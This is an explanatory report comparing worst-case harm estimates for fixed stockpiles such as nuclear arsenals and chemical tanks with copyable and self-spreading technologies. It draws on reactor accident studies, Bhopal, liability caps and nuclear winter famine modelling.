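# Worst-case harm from a single misuse: copyable and self-spreading technologies compared with fixed stockpiles

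## What a worst-case estimate is and how dangerous technologies are supplied

A worst-case estimate of misuse estimates the most harm someone could deliberately do with a dangerous technology. Regulators need these estimates to decide what to license and guard, insurers to decide what they can cover, and builders to decide what to release. The method of estimation depends on how people get the technology. If it comes from a fixed stockpile, such as a store of ten bombs, the number in the store limits how many a thief could take. A computer file can be copied without removing the original, so nobody can tell by inspecting it how many copies exist. A contagious virus can multiply after a single theft, because the people who catch it make more of it.

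**Misuse** is the deliberate use of a technology to do harm. It excludes accidents, although some of the methods for estimating worst-case harm come from studies of accidents, especially at nuclear reactors. A **single incident** is one attack or release, together with all its consequences. Attacks that use the same leaked design count as separate incidents.

### Bounds, estimates and expected harm

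People use "worst case" for two different figures. The **worst credible case** is the largest harm for which somebody can describe a complete and physically possible chain of events. An **upper bound** is a figure that the harm cannot exceed if stated assumptions hold. The true maximum lies between the two, and the gap can be enormous. For example, the world's population is a valid upper bound on the deaths from any attack, but it is too high to be useful.

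A **best estimate** is the value that an assessor thinks is closest to the truth, and careful assessors give a range with it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The range shows how unsure the experts are about a quantity in the model, such as the damage from a successful attack. It doesn't show how much that quantity varies from one attack to the next, so the highest plausible value is not a worst-case estimate. An expert could be nearly certain of the average damage but have no idea how damaging the worst attack might be.

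**Expected harm** is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that each year technology A has a one-in-ten chance of being used in an attack that kills 100 people, technology B has a one-in-100,000 chance of being used in an attack that kills a million, and neither can cause any other harm. Expected harm is 0.1 × 100 = 10 deaths a year for A, and 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 deaths a year for B. For both, the most likely outcome in any year is no attack. But the worst case for B is ten thousand times the worst case for A. An insurer with funds for a thousand deaths could pay for an attack with A every year but could not pay for a single attack with B. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one attack with A is above 99%, so people will learn roughly how dangerous it is. The chance for B is about one in 2,000, so people would almost certainly see no attacks whether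 or not the danger was real.

For this reason the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, rejected the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. They defined risk as a list of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its damage. From this list they drew a curve showing the probability of at least each level of damage. Expected harm is the area under the curve. A's curve is high and short and B's is very low and very long, but the areas under them are equal. The worst case is the point where the curve ends, which can't be determined from the area alone. If the curve falls so slowly that rare, huge events make up most of the area, the risk has a **heavy tail**.

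Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief stated as a number. An attack that nobody has ever carried out has no trials to count, so any probability assigned to it is a degree of belief.

### Why a worse case is nearly always imaginable

Every worst-case figure depends on assumptions about the attacker, the targets and the response. British emergency planning for natural disease is a well-documented example. Planners use a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) adds that such a scenario is not a prediction of what is most likely to happen.

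The 2019 scenario for pandemic influenza was 32.8 million casualties, half the population, and 820,000 deaths, or one death for every 40 people who fall ill. The 2016 figures, 30 million casualties and 750,000 deaths, give the same ratio, so the increase came from a larger population count and not from assuming a deadlier virus. Assuming that a larger share of the population falls ill, or that a larger share of the ill die, would produce a worse case. The 2026 guide still assumes that half the population falls ill, but says the true share could be higher or lower.

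For a new infectious disease other than influenza, the 2019 worst-case estimate was 200 deaths. Heather Hallett, the judge who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, explains in *Module 1 report* (2024) that the health department based this number only on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which had not spread well enough to become a pandemic. An expert committee had called an event of that kind likely, but had warned that it could not say anything more about its likelihood or impact. The new coronavirus that appeared in late 2019 did spread well enough, and by March 2024 countries had reported over 7 million deaths from Covid-19.

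Hallett found that the planners had treated influenza deaths as inevitable and had not considered suppressing the disease, which makes their figure too high for a country that acts in time. They had also overlooked the damage the response could do, which makes the figure too low. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that planners stop relying on single scenarios and assess a wider range.

Targets change as well. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was one of the first to warn a wide public about self-replicating technology, but in *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) judged that runaway copying inside a computer network would at worst disable a machine or take down a network service. The 2026 British register includes cyber attacks on water infrastructure. A program no more sophisticated than those of 2000 could do more harm now if it can reach more of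 what people depend on.

Critics of an American reactor study raised a general form of this problem when they objected that the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category, "other", for the scenarios not on the list, and estimating its probability from the evidence that nothing in it has happened so far. This is reasonable for estimating a total probability, but it helps much less with a worst-case estimate because it doesn't estimate how much harm the unimagined events would do. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) catalogues the mistakes people make with scenarios, including a family that systematically understates the range of what could happen.

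### The test for "credible"

A worst-case estimate needs a limit, because people can always imagine something worse. American environmental regulators ran into this problem. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which then set the rules for federal environmental reviews, issued regulations requiring a "worst case analysis" from any federal agency that went ahead with a project despite important gaps in what it knew about the environmental effects. The regulations took effect in 1979. The council withdrew the requirement in the Federal Register (1986) because it could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Some commenters feared that this would weaken protection, which the council denied. Agencies still had to evaluate low-probability catastrophes, provided that the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence and not on pure conjecture. The council used the dictionary definition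 of "credible", "capable of being believed", and looked for theories and research methods that scientists generally accept.

The British test differs by also setting a threshold of likelihood. This works for floods, which have a long record, but works badly for unprecedented attacks, because nobody knows their probability. Betz (2010) argues in *What's the worst case?* that because many systems, including the climate, do not allow reliable probabilistic forecasts, a worst case needs another kind of justification, one that distinguishes between types of possibility. For misuse, the most important distinction is between harm that someone has shown to be possible and harm that nobody has yet ruled out.

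The test used in the rest of this report therefore sets no minimum probability, so even a very unlikely case can pass. A case is credible if someone can set out every step from the attacker's first act to the final harm, if no step needs more people, material, energy or time than the attacker could have, and if a past event, an experiment or a model that specialists accept supports each step. A case with a missing step fails even if its outcome sounds plausible. The steps can be general because the test concerns quantities and causes, not instructions.

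In 2019, a coronavirus that spread like influenza would probably have counted as a plausible worst case. SARS had shown that a new coronavirus could move between people and kill them, and influenza had shown how far a respiratory virus could travel. This is easier to say in hindsight, but the official figure of 200 deaths was not based on anyone having shown that a step in this scenario would fail.

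### Three kinds of supply

A **fixed stockpile** is a countable set of weapons or materials that shrinks with use and is slow or expensive to replace. Nuclear warheads are the standard example. A **copyable technology** is one whose essential part is information, so people can take or share it without removing the original. Examples include software and **open-weight models**, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, keep and run. A **self-spreading agent**, such as a contagious pathogen or a computer worm, makes more of itself after release without further work by the attacker. The term **replicable technologies** covers both copyable technologies and self-spreading agents.

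Stockpiled, copyable and self-spreading technologies differ in practice in who or what makes the next unit. An attacker with a fixed stockpile has only the existing units until somebody builds more. An attacker with a copyable technology can make more at the **marginal cost of reproduction**, which is the cost of one more working copy once the first exists. Victims' own bodies or computers reproduce a self-spreading agent, with no further work by the attacker. Growth then continues until it reaches a **ceiling** set by the number of targets or susceptible hosts, the available energy, or the defenders' response.

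Joy wrote that "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". The essay claims both that the new technologies replicate themselves and that knowledge alone will be enough to use them, without large facilities or rare materials. These claims need separate treatment because a technology can have either property without the other, and most of the difficult cases have only one.

The design for a nuclear bomb is easy to copy, but building the bomb also requires fissile material. Joy noted that building nuclear weapons took both protected information and raw materials that were effectively unavailable. Fissile material is the **bottleneck input**, the scarce input that still limits use when the design is free. For estimating harm, nuclear weapons therefore belong with the stockpiles, and the quantity to count is the fissile material. If that material became easy to make, nuclear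 weapons would move into the copyable category, even with the same design.

A pathogen that does not pass between people resembles a stockpile within one incident and a copyable technology across many. It multiplies inside each victim but goes no further, so the harm from one release depends on how much the attacker had and how many people the release reached, much as with a poison. But anyone who keeps a living sample can grow more, so the amount a laboratory holds today does not limit how much a thief could have next year or how much remains after a theft.

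The printable gun is copyable but not self-spreading. Its file can reach any number of people, but each of them needs a printer, material, time and ammunition, and each printed gun can do only the harm that one gun can do. A worm is both copyable and self-spreading, because a thief can duplicate its file and the program also duplicates itself.

### Harm per use, uses at one time, and users

The phrase "scale of misuse" often conflates three quantities: the harm from one use, the number of uses at one time, and the number of people able to use the technology. Suppose a device can kill at most ten people. An attacker who sets off a hundred of them together can kill 1,000 in a single incident. A hundred unconnected attackers who each use one at different times during a year can also kill 1,000, but the worst single incident remains ten deaths, and hospitals and police respond to the attacks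 one at a time. The printable gun increases the number of people able to act without changing the harm per use. Contagion increases the harm per use but not the number of people able to act, since a single release counts as one use however far it spreads.

Formulas for expected harm tend to leave out how closely attempts are spaced in time. Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) combine the first two factors and write expected harm as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that one succeeds and h is the harm if it does. N is the same whether a hundred attempts occur within one hour or over twelve months. This matters little for an annual total, but a worst-case estimate has to distinguish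 the two cases because simultaneous attacks can exhaust the defenders.

The same care applies to **uplift**, the increase a tool provides in an attacker's chance of success or in the harm done. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes between a higher chance of success, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to hit larger and better-defended victims. Only the last makes an individual attack bigger. In the central calculations of Anterola and colleagues, AI increases the number of attacks and makes some of them more likely to succeed, but the harm per successful attack stays fixed. A large total from such a model is therefore not evidence that any single attack could be large. The paper cautions that its figures are annual sums, whereas the billion-dollar threshold in California's AI safety law applies to a single incident.

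### Deaths and dollars

Most estimates are given in deaths or dollars. According to a summary by Anterola and colleagues, the California law and a similar one in New York use both, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

Deaths are relatively easy to compare across technologies, but a death count leaves out injuries and lasting illness, as well as the other harms Hallett lists from Covid-19, such as lost schooling, mental illness and closed businesses. A dollar estimate can include some of these harms, but it depends heavily on which costs are counted. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This includes spending on defence, which no particular attack causes,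 and excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate, partly because most victims never file a complaint with an American agency.

Combining deaths and dollars into one figure requires putting a price on a life, and assessors who agree on every fact can still disagree about that price. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to treat loss of life and loss of property as separate dimensions of damage. The UK government scores seven dimensions, from human welfare to the environment, and bases the overall rating mainly on the most severe consequences. Estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons are usually given in deaths, and estimates for computer worms in dollars. A worm that shuts down hospitals does both kinds of harm, so an estimate of its harm should give both numbers.

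## Accident analogies and the worst accident a site can have

Much of the method for estimating worst cases comes from nuclear reactors and chemical plants, where the danger is a known amount of hazardous material in a known place. Engineers start with that amount, estimate the fraction that would escape, use the weather to work out where it would go, and count the people it would reach. Suppose a tank holds 100 tonnes of toxic gas, half of it escapes, and the wind carries it over 10,000 people, killing one in fifty. The estimate is 200 deaths.

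The amount on site is the most certain of these numbers, because people can measure it and no accident can release more than that. The others depend partly on luck. If the fraction that escapes, the wind and the number of people nearby are independent, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being close to its worst, all three will be that bad in only one accident in a thousand. An estimate that assumes the worst value for everything therefore describes a possible but very unusual accident.

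### Maximum credible and design-basis accidents

In the 1950s, companies that wanted to build American reactors sent the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reports on the **maximum credible accident**. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the AEC's regulatory work. In *10 CFR 2.802 Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria*, a petition to change the rules on radiation doses, NRC engineer John Parillo (2019) defines the term as the credible accident with the worst consequences for the surrounding public during the plant's lifetime. "Credible" here is a judgement about likelihood, whereas the previous section's test for a worst credible case requires a complete chain of events but no minimum probability.

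Applicants generally assumed that much of the reactor core would melt but that the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, would hold and leak only at the rate its designers allowed for. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that when everyone relied on containment, "the consequence of even the worst accident was zero". Even so, the AEC complained in 1959 that applicants' estimates varied widely, more because of differences in engineers' judgment than differences in the reactors.

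When the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) proposed rules for choosing reactor sites, researchers at the University of Michigan's law school doubted that anyone could identify a "maximum believable accident" precisely. The AEC's *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961) includes their objection and one from Oak Ridge. One stated aim of the draft rules was that even an accident too serious to count as credible should not kill a catastrophic number of people. Oak Ridge thought it unreasonable to make designers plan for an incredible accident that nobody had specified. The AEC dropped this wording from the final rule of 1962 but still required reactors to be some distance from large towns, on the grounds that accidents worse than the "maximum credible accident" were conceivable.

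The modern term is **design-basis accident**, which the NRC's *Design-basis accident* page defines as an accident that a plant must be able to withstand without losing the systems that protect the public. It is a target for designers, and worse accidents can happen. The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* page describes these as possible accident sequences that designers did not fully consider because they seemed too unlikely. One example is the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, where a tsunami higher than the sea wall flooded the site.

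In July 2026 the NRC proposed adding formal definitions of design-basis and beyond-design-basis events to its regulations, according to *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026). *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Balch & Bingham, adds that NRC staff would have to publish data-backed criteria for sorting events into the two categories. Engineers have such data for pump failures and power cuts, but not for a kind of sabotage that nobody has tried.

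### Reactor estimates since 1957

The most famous worst-case study of a reactor is the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC)'s *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually known as WASH-740. Congress had asked for it while preparing a law on liability for nuclear accidents. Brookhaven National Laboratory imagined that a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, 30 miles upwind of a major city, lost its coolant, and that the emergency cooling and containment both failed. Half of the core then escaped into the air as fine particles, in the worst weather. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* summarises the estimated harm as up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Experts polled by the AEC put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year.

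WASH-740 fails the test for a worst credible case because Brookhaven did not explain how half a core could escape in that form. It is also not an upper bound for reactors in general. When Brookhaven repeated the study in 1964–65 for the larger reactors then planned, it estimated up to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. The NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock (2021), explains in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the estimates rose because bigger reactors produce more fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms.

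The AEC did not publish the revision, and campaigners obtained it only in 1973. The agency had tried to put the deaths in context by estimating their probability. One contractor concluded that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow up to two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate ranged from one in 100 million to one in ten quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff decided the estimates were useless.

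The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, replaced the single worst case with 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population, each with its own probability, and allowed for evacuation. Its largest result was 3,300 deaths within about a year of the accident, with a probability of about one in a billion per plant per year. This is close to the 1957 figure by coincidence. A typical plant by then produced 1,000 megawatts of electricity, compared with 100 to 200 for a "large" one in 1957, but the study made milder assumptions about the release. Critics attacked the study's statistics so strongly that the NRC partly disowned it in 1979, although Wellock credits it with identifying weaknesses that contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that year.

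In 1982 Sandia National Laboratories returned to assuming a large release, applied the same one to sites across the United States, and used local weather and population to calculate the harm. This is a good way to compare sites but does not estimate what an accident would do. Summaries of the study differ on its highest death toll. Some give about 50,000 deaths, at Indian Point near New York City, while the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor (2007) gives 100,000 early deaths, at the Salem plant near Wilmington, Delaware.

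Later official figures are far lower. The NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* (2012) put the risk of early death close to zero. It argued that older studies had exaggerated the damage to the core and the amount released, and had ignored improvements in plant design and emergency planning. These are good reasons for a lower estimate. But the study also concentrated on accident sequences expected at least once in a million reactor-years, or once in ten million if the release bypassed the containment. A saboteur might cause a sequence that this screening removed.

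### What Chernobyl and Fukushima did

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine came closer than any other accident to the assumptions of WASH-740, the 1957 study. The reactor had no containment building, and the fire burned for days. Two workers died immediately from their injuries and 28 people died of acute radiation sickness, about a hundredth of the 3,400 deaths estimated in WASH-740. Heat carried much of the radioactive material high into the air, and it spread thinly over a huge area. Estimates of the eventual cancer deaths range from about 4,000 to 90,000, so the long-term toll may well exceed 3,400.

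Three reactors melted down at Fukushima. The Japanese government has attributed one cancer death to the radiation, while local authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and the hardships that followed. Damage to the public has passed $90 billion, according to media reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). That exceeds the property damage in WASH-740, about $57 billion in 2012 prices, and the maximum in the 1975 study, roughly $60 billion in 2012 prices (originally $14 billion). The old worst cases therefore greatly overestimated early deaths and underestimated financial damage.

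The estimates could also be too low for land. The largest accident in the 1975 study would have required people to leave 290 square miles. The Soviet authorities cleared a zone 30 kilometres in radius around Chernobyl, which is about 1,090 square miles. The comparison is a little unfair because the study covered only American water-cooled reactors, which differ in design from Chernobyl's.

Fukushima also shows how poorly an inventory predicts the release. The affected reactors and storage pools held 854 tonnes of fuel, compared with 190 tonnes in the Chernobyl reactor. But most of the material at Fukushima stayed where it was, and estimates of the radioactivity that reached the air are only about a fourteenth to a sixth of the figure for Chernobyl.

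### The chemical rule and Bhopal

American chemical plants follow a much simpler rule. The EPA, the federal environmental regulator, defines a worst-case release as the largest quantity that could escape if one vessel or pipe failed and that would spread danger the farthest. If a company has two 40-tonne tanks separated by a closed valve, it counts 40 tonnes, not 80. A smaller tank can be the worst case if it is hotter, under higher pressure or nearer the site boundary.

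In this calculation, the company may count its own limits on how full a tank can be. It may also count passive safeguards, which work without power or people, such as a wall around the tank. According to SCDHEC's *Accidental Releases Analyzing Worst Case Scenarios*, a guide from South Carolina's environmental department, it may not count anything else, which excludes a sprinkler that has to switch on.

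The plainest example of an inventory bound is a site's largest tank, whose contents limit the release if only one tank fails. The EPA's *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels* confirms that companies need not model several vessels releasing gas together. But according to the consultancy Primatech, the EPA once listed numerous incidents involving vessels stored together and asked for comments on whether counting everything in one location would better represent the true worst case.

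The disaster at Bhopal, India, is a good test of the rule. In December 1984, about 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped from a tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant. The state government later confirmed 3,787 deaths. Other estimates exceed 15,000, and more than half a million people reported injuries. The gas came from a single tank, so the EPA's later assumption would have been correct. But the company's own rules limited each tank to half its capacity, or about 30 tonnes, and this one held about 42. An estimate based on that limit would have been too low by more than a quarter.

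Even the correct tonnage would have been a poor guide to the number of deaths, because it limited only how much gas could escape. How many people the gas killed depended on the population nearby and the state of the safeguards. People lived right up to the edge of the plant, and most were asleep. The refrigeration that should have kept the tank cool was off, the flare that should have burned escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber that should have neutralised the gas was overwhelmed.

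### Losses above the liability cap

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, the year of WASH-740. It capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at $560 million, 8% of the property damage estimated in the study. Today, the owner of each reactor site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If damage to the public exceeds that, every large reactor in the country contributes up to about $158 million. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists 95 contributing reactors as of July 2025, for a total of about $15.5 billion including the private insurance. A 5% surcharge can raise this to about $16.3 billion.

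The industry owes nothing above that amount. Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not specify where the money would come from. Even the industry's share could arrive slowly, since reactor owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, and at that rate the full contribution takes more than six years. An accident like Fukushima, with three reactors at one site, would have a higher limit of $47.8 billion, about half of what Fukushima has cost.

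The cap reflects how much insurance the industry can provide, though it is sometimes mistaken for an official estimate of the worst accident. If a company opened another large reactor in Texas, the cap for an accident in Pennsylvania would rise by about $158 million, although the Pennsylvania plant would be no more dangerous. The largest payout so far, for Three Mile Island, was about $71 million. The act also covers claims from theft and sabotage, so insurers in this one industry have already accepted that the same fund must pay for accidents and attacks.

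### Where the accident analogy breaks

Anyone who estimates the harm from an attack by looking at accidents assumes that harm stays near its source, that safeguards fail independently, that conditions at the time are random, and that operators learn from one event before the next. None of these assumptions holds perfectly even for accidents. Chernobyl, for example, contaminated land up to 500 kilometres away. But an intelligent attacker undermines some of these assumptions more than others.

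Of the premises drawn from accidents, the one that best applies to deliberate misuse is that harm stays near its source. Gas and fallout thin out as they travel, whether the release was accidental or deliberate. An attacker can get around this only by moving the material before releasing it, which is possible for anything small enough to steal but not for a reactor core.

Whether safeguards fail independently matters most when estimating probabilities. Suppose that a plant has three safeguards and each fails once in a thousand times. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a billion times. If one fire can disable all three, the probability that they all fail is close to the probability of the fire. American reactor engineers disagreed about this in the late 1960s when they estimated the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when something went wrong. General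 Electric, which built reactors, put it at less than one in 400 trillion. Independent experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000, and Wellock describes a common defect that had disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. Engineers had also realised in 1966 that a molten core might break through the containment, so one failure could cause the next.

An accident exposes a weakness shared by several safeguards by chance, whereas a competent attacker looks for one or attacks the safeguards one after another until none is left. Multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates therefore doesn't give the probability that an attack will defeat them all.

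An attacker can also reduce the role of chance. In the 1975 study, 3,300 deaths had a probability of one in a billion, partly because the weather and the exposed population both had to be unfavourable on the day the reactor failed. An attacker who can wait can choose a day when both are. In the example at the start of this section, an attacker could plan to cause the accident that happens once in a thousand times. The attacker may still make mistakes, and many would-be attackers are incompetent, but we cannot learn from an accident record how often they would succeed.

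Learning from experience protects against accidents. The 1975 study avoided multiplying its risk for one reactor by 1,000 to predict the risk from a future fleet, because experience with cars and aircraft suggested that later reactors would be safer. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up their own sites. Defenders also learn from attacks, but attackers can read the same reports and look for weaknesses the defenders have not yet fixed. If attackers strike several sites on the same day, defenders have no time to apply lessons from one site to the others.

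### Why an inventory still limits sabotage

An attacker can defeat every safeguard and choose the worst day of the year, but still cannot release more than the plant holds. Union Carbide has always maintained that an employee sabotaged the tank at Bhopal, while others blame bad maintenance. The tank held about 42 tonnes either way, so the dispute matters for assigning blame and estimating how often such releases happen, but doesn't change the largest possible release.

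For the same reason, studies that assume a large release are more useful for assessing sabotage than their reputation as accident predictions suggests. Critics objected that nobody had shown how so much material could get out. That objection is sound when the result is presented as a worst credible case, but much weaker when it is presented as an upper bound, because an upper bound requires only a complete inventory and a limit on the harm each part can do.

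The inventory must include everything that a single incident could reach. The EPA's single-tank scenario underestimates the release if an attacker can open three tanks, and one tsunami wrecked three reactors at Fukushima. An assessor who is unsure how many tanks or sites an attacker could reach can add them all up. The total may be too large to be useful for planning, but it is finite and people can check it. Owners can also reduce it, since halving the contents of every tank halves the most that can escape.

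The argument works because all the harm comes from what the site stores, and an accident can't release more than that. With a self-spreading agent, most of what reaches the victims did not exist when the attacker released it. If the amount doubles at each step, one unit becomes more than a million after twenty steps. Halving the starting amount then delays the growth by only one doubling, unless the agent dies out early. The AEC could limit the harm from a reactor by keeping it away from a city, but distance helps less with a self-spreading agent because infected people travel.

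The inventory fails in another way for a copyable technology, because the copies that do the harm can be anywhere. Under a rule like the EPA's, the owner would record one file even if strangers were running copies of it on a million computers.

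## How a fixed stockpile limits harm

The most harm anyone can do with a fixed stockpile is the number of items multiplied by the most harm one item can do. If a country owns ten devices that can each kill at most 1,000 people, all ten together can kill at most 10,000.

The total harm is usually lower than the number of devices multiplied by the most harm one device could do, because few places would suffer that much from an attack. If one device would kill 1,000 people in the most crowded place, 900 in the next and 100 fewer in each place after that, ten devices would kill 5,500 people rather than 10,000, with the tenth adding only 100 deaths.

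If thieves take two of the ten devices, they can kill at most 2,000 people, and the owner, with eight left, can kill at most 8,000. The combined limit is still 10,000 because the theft moved capacity without adding any. But the theft may have made harm far more likely. If the owner had a one-in-10,000 chance of using all ten devices that year, expected deaths before the theft were 0.55. If the thieves have an even chance of using their two in the most crowded places, expected deaths rise to about 950.

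The value of h has to allow for anyone who might get hold of a device. An army might plan to use one against a remote airfield, but a thief might want to kill as many people as possible. To be safe, h should also be calculated as if nobody gets treatment, because simultaneous attacks can overwhelm hospitals.

### One warhead, one arsenal and every arsenal

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, or 15 kilotons. It killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of that year. Many cities are now more crowded, and in a scenario for a war between India and Pakistan, 100 bombs of the same size kill 27 million people directly, an average of 270,000 each. With 250 bombs of 100 kilotons, the direct deaths rise to 127 million, an average of about 510,000 each.

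These are averages over many targets, so a strike on the most crowded target would kill more people. One stolen 100-kiloton warhead could therefore kill more than half a million people if it worked as designed. An improvised device would probably be smaller and might not work at all. Deaths rise more slowly than explosive power. In the same set of scenarios, 250 bombs of 15 kilotons kill 52 million people, and increasing each bomb to 100 kilotons, nearly seven times the power, multiplies the deaths by only about 2.4.

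For a whole arsenal, N is an estimate, because most governments keep the number secret. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that nine countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. About 9,745 of the warheads were in military stockpiles and available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists page since updated, estimates the usable warheads by country: Russia 4,400, the United States 3,700, China 620, France 290, Britain 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60.

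If all 60 North Korean warheads were as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and exploded over cities as crowded as those in the Indian and Pakistani scenario, they would kill about 16 million people. At 100 kilotons each, they would kill about 31 million. Neither figure is an upper bound, because both use the average deaths per warhead, not the maximum.

This method exaggerates the harm from larger arsenals. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on nuclear force requirements reports Cold War estimates by the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office of the damage American retaliation would do to the Soviet Union. A hundred one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15% of the population, and 200 would kill 21%. That is an average of about 370,000 deaths per warhead for the first hundred and 150,000 for the second hundred. Industrial damage per warhead would fall even more sharply,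 with the first hundred destroying 59% of Soviet industry and the second hundred only another 13%.

In the largest scenario that food researchers have recently studied, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons explode over cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and western Europe, directly killing 360 million people, or about 82,000 per warhead. If every usable warhead in the world killed that many, the total would be about 800 million. That total is too high if the first 4,400 have already hit the most crowded targets, and too low if many of the others explode in countries the scenario leaves out, such as India.

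The world had about 70,300 warheads at the peak in 1986, nearly six times as many as now. At 82,000 deaths each, they would have killed 5.8 billion people, more than the roughly five billion then alive. Attackers would have had no one left to kill long before they used every warhead, so cutting the stockpile by five-sixths since then has probably reduced the possible deaths by much less than five-sixths.

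### Smoke, cooling and famine

All these figures count people killed by the explosions and their immediate effects, but not people who might starve thousands of kilometres away. Burning cities produce soot, and if the fires are hot enough, it may rise into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Rain cannot wash it out there, so it could block sunlight for years, cool the surface and ruin harvests. Scientists in the 1980s called the most extreme version of this effect **nuclear winter**.

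In 2022, climate, crop and fishery modellers calculated how much food each country would have after six possible wars. The first five wars in this table are between India and Pakistan, and the last is the 4,400-warhead war.

| Warheads | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 | 255 |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 | 926 |
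| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 | 5,341 |

The modellers put each amount of soot into a climate model and used the resulting temperature, rain and sunlight to estimate catches of sea fish and harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. The calories from these crops fall by 7% over the first five years with 5 million tonnes of soot, and by about 90% in the third and fourth years with 150 million tonnes. The last column gives the number of people left with nothing to eat by the end of the second year if each country feeds as many of its people as it can.

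Famine doesn't follow the stockpile calculation, because the harm from one warhead depends on how many others explode. That means nobody can work out h by studying a single warhead. Going from 100 to 250 bombs of the same size less than doubles the direct deaths, as one would expect when the most crowded targets are hit first, but it multiplies the number of people without food by 3.6. The two scenarios are set in different years, which may explain part of the difference.

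The results also depend heavily on how people respond. The modellers assumed that countries would stop trading food, use up their stores in the first year and give people half of the grain that animals now eat. In the smallest war, the end of trade may matter more than the soot. By the same method, ending all food trade in 2010, with no war, would have left about 5% of the population, or 350 million people, without enough food. That is more than the 255 million in the table because in the war scenario people eat some of the animals' grain.

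With 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could still feed everyone if countries divided food equally, wasted none and gave people all the crops now fed to livestock, but with 150 million tonnes even these measures would not be enough. The modellers did not account for new farming methods or unusual foods such as seaweed, which could save lives, or for shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which could cause more deaths.

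India and Pakistan have about 360 warheads between them, so they could not fight the 500-warhead war today. They have enough for the 250-warhead wars, although the worst of these requires every warhead to yield 100 kilotons and hit a city. The largest war uses 4,400 warheads, a little over half of the 8,100 that Russia and the United States have available.

At Congress's request, the National Academies independently reviewed this research in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review committee proposed four scenarios for future modelling, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. It did no modelling itself, did not estimate deaths for any scenario, and left out radioactive fallout because that was outside its assignment. It criticised earlier studies for assuming that countries would use their entire arsenals, and thought that about half was more likely. That is a good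 reason to lower a best estimate but a weaker one to lower a worst-case estimate, since a country could use more than half its arsenal.

The committee found that uncertainty builds up at each step from the explosions to the harvests. If an estimate has five steps and each is wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 32. The committee considered the fires, their smoke, and the effects on ecosystems and society especially uncertain. Researchers know less about how much there is to burn in a city than in a forest.

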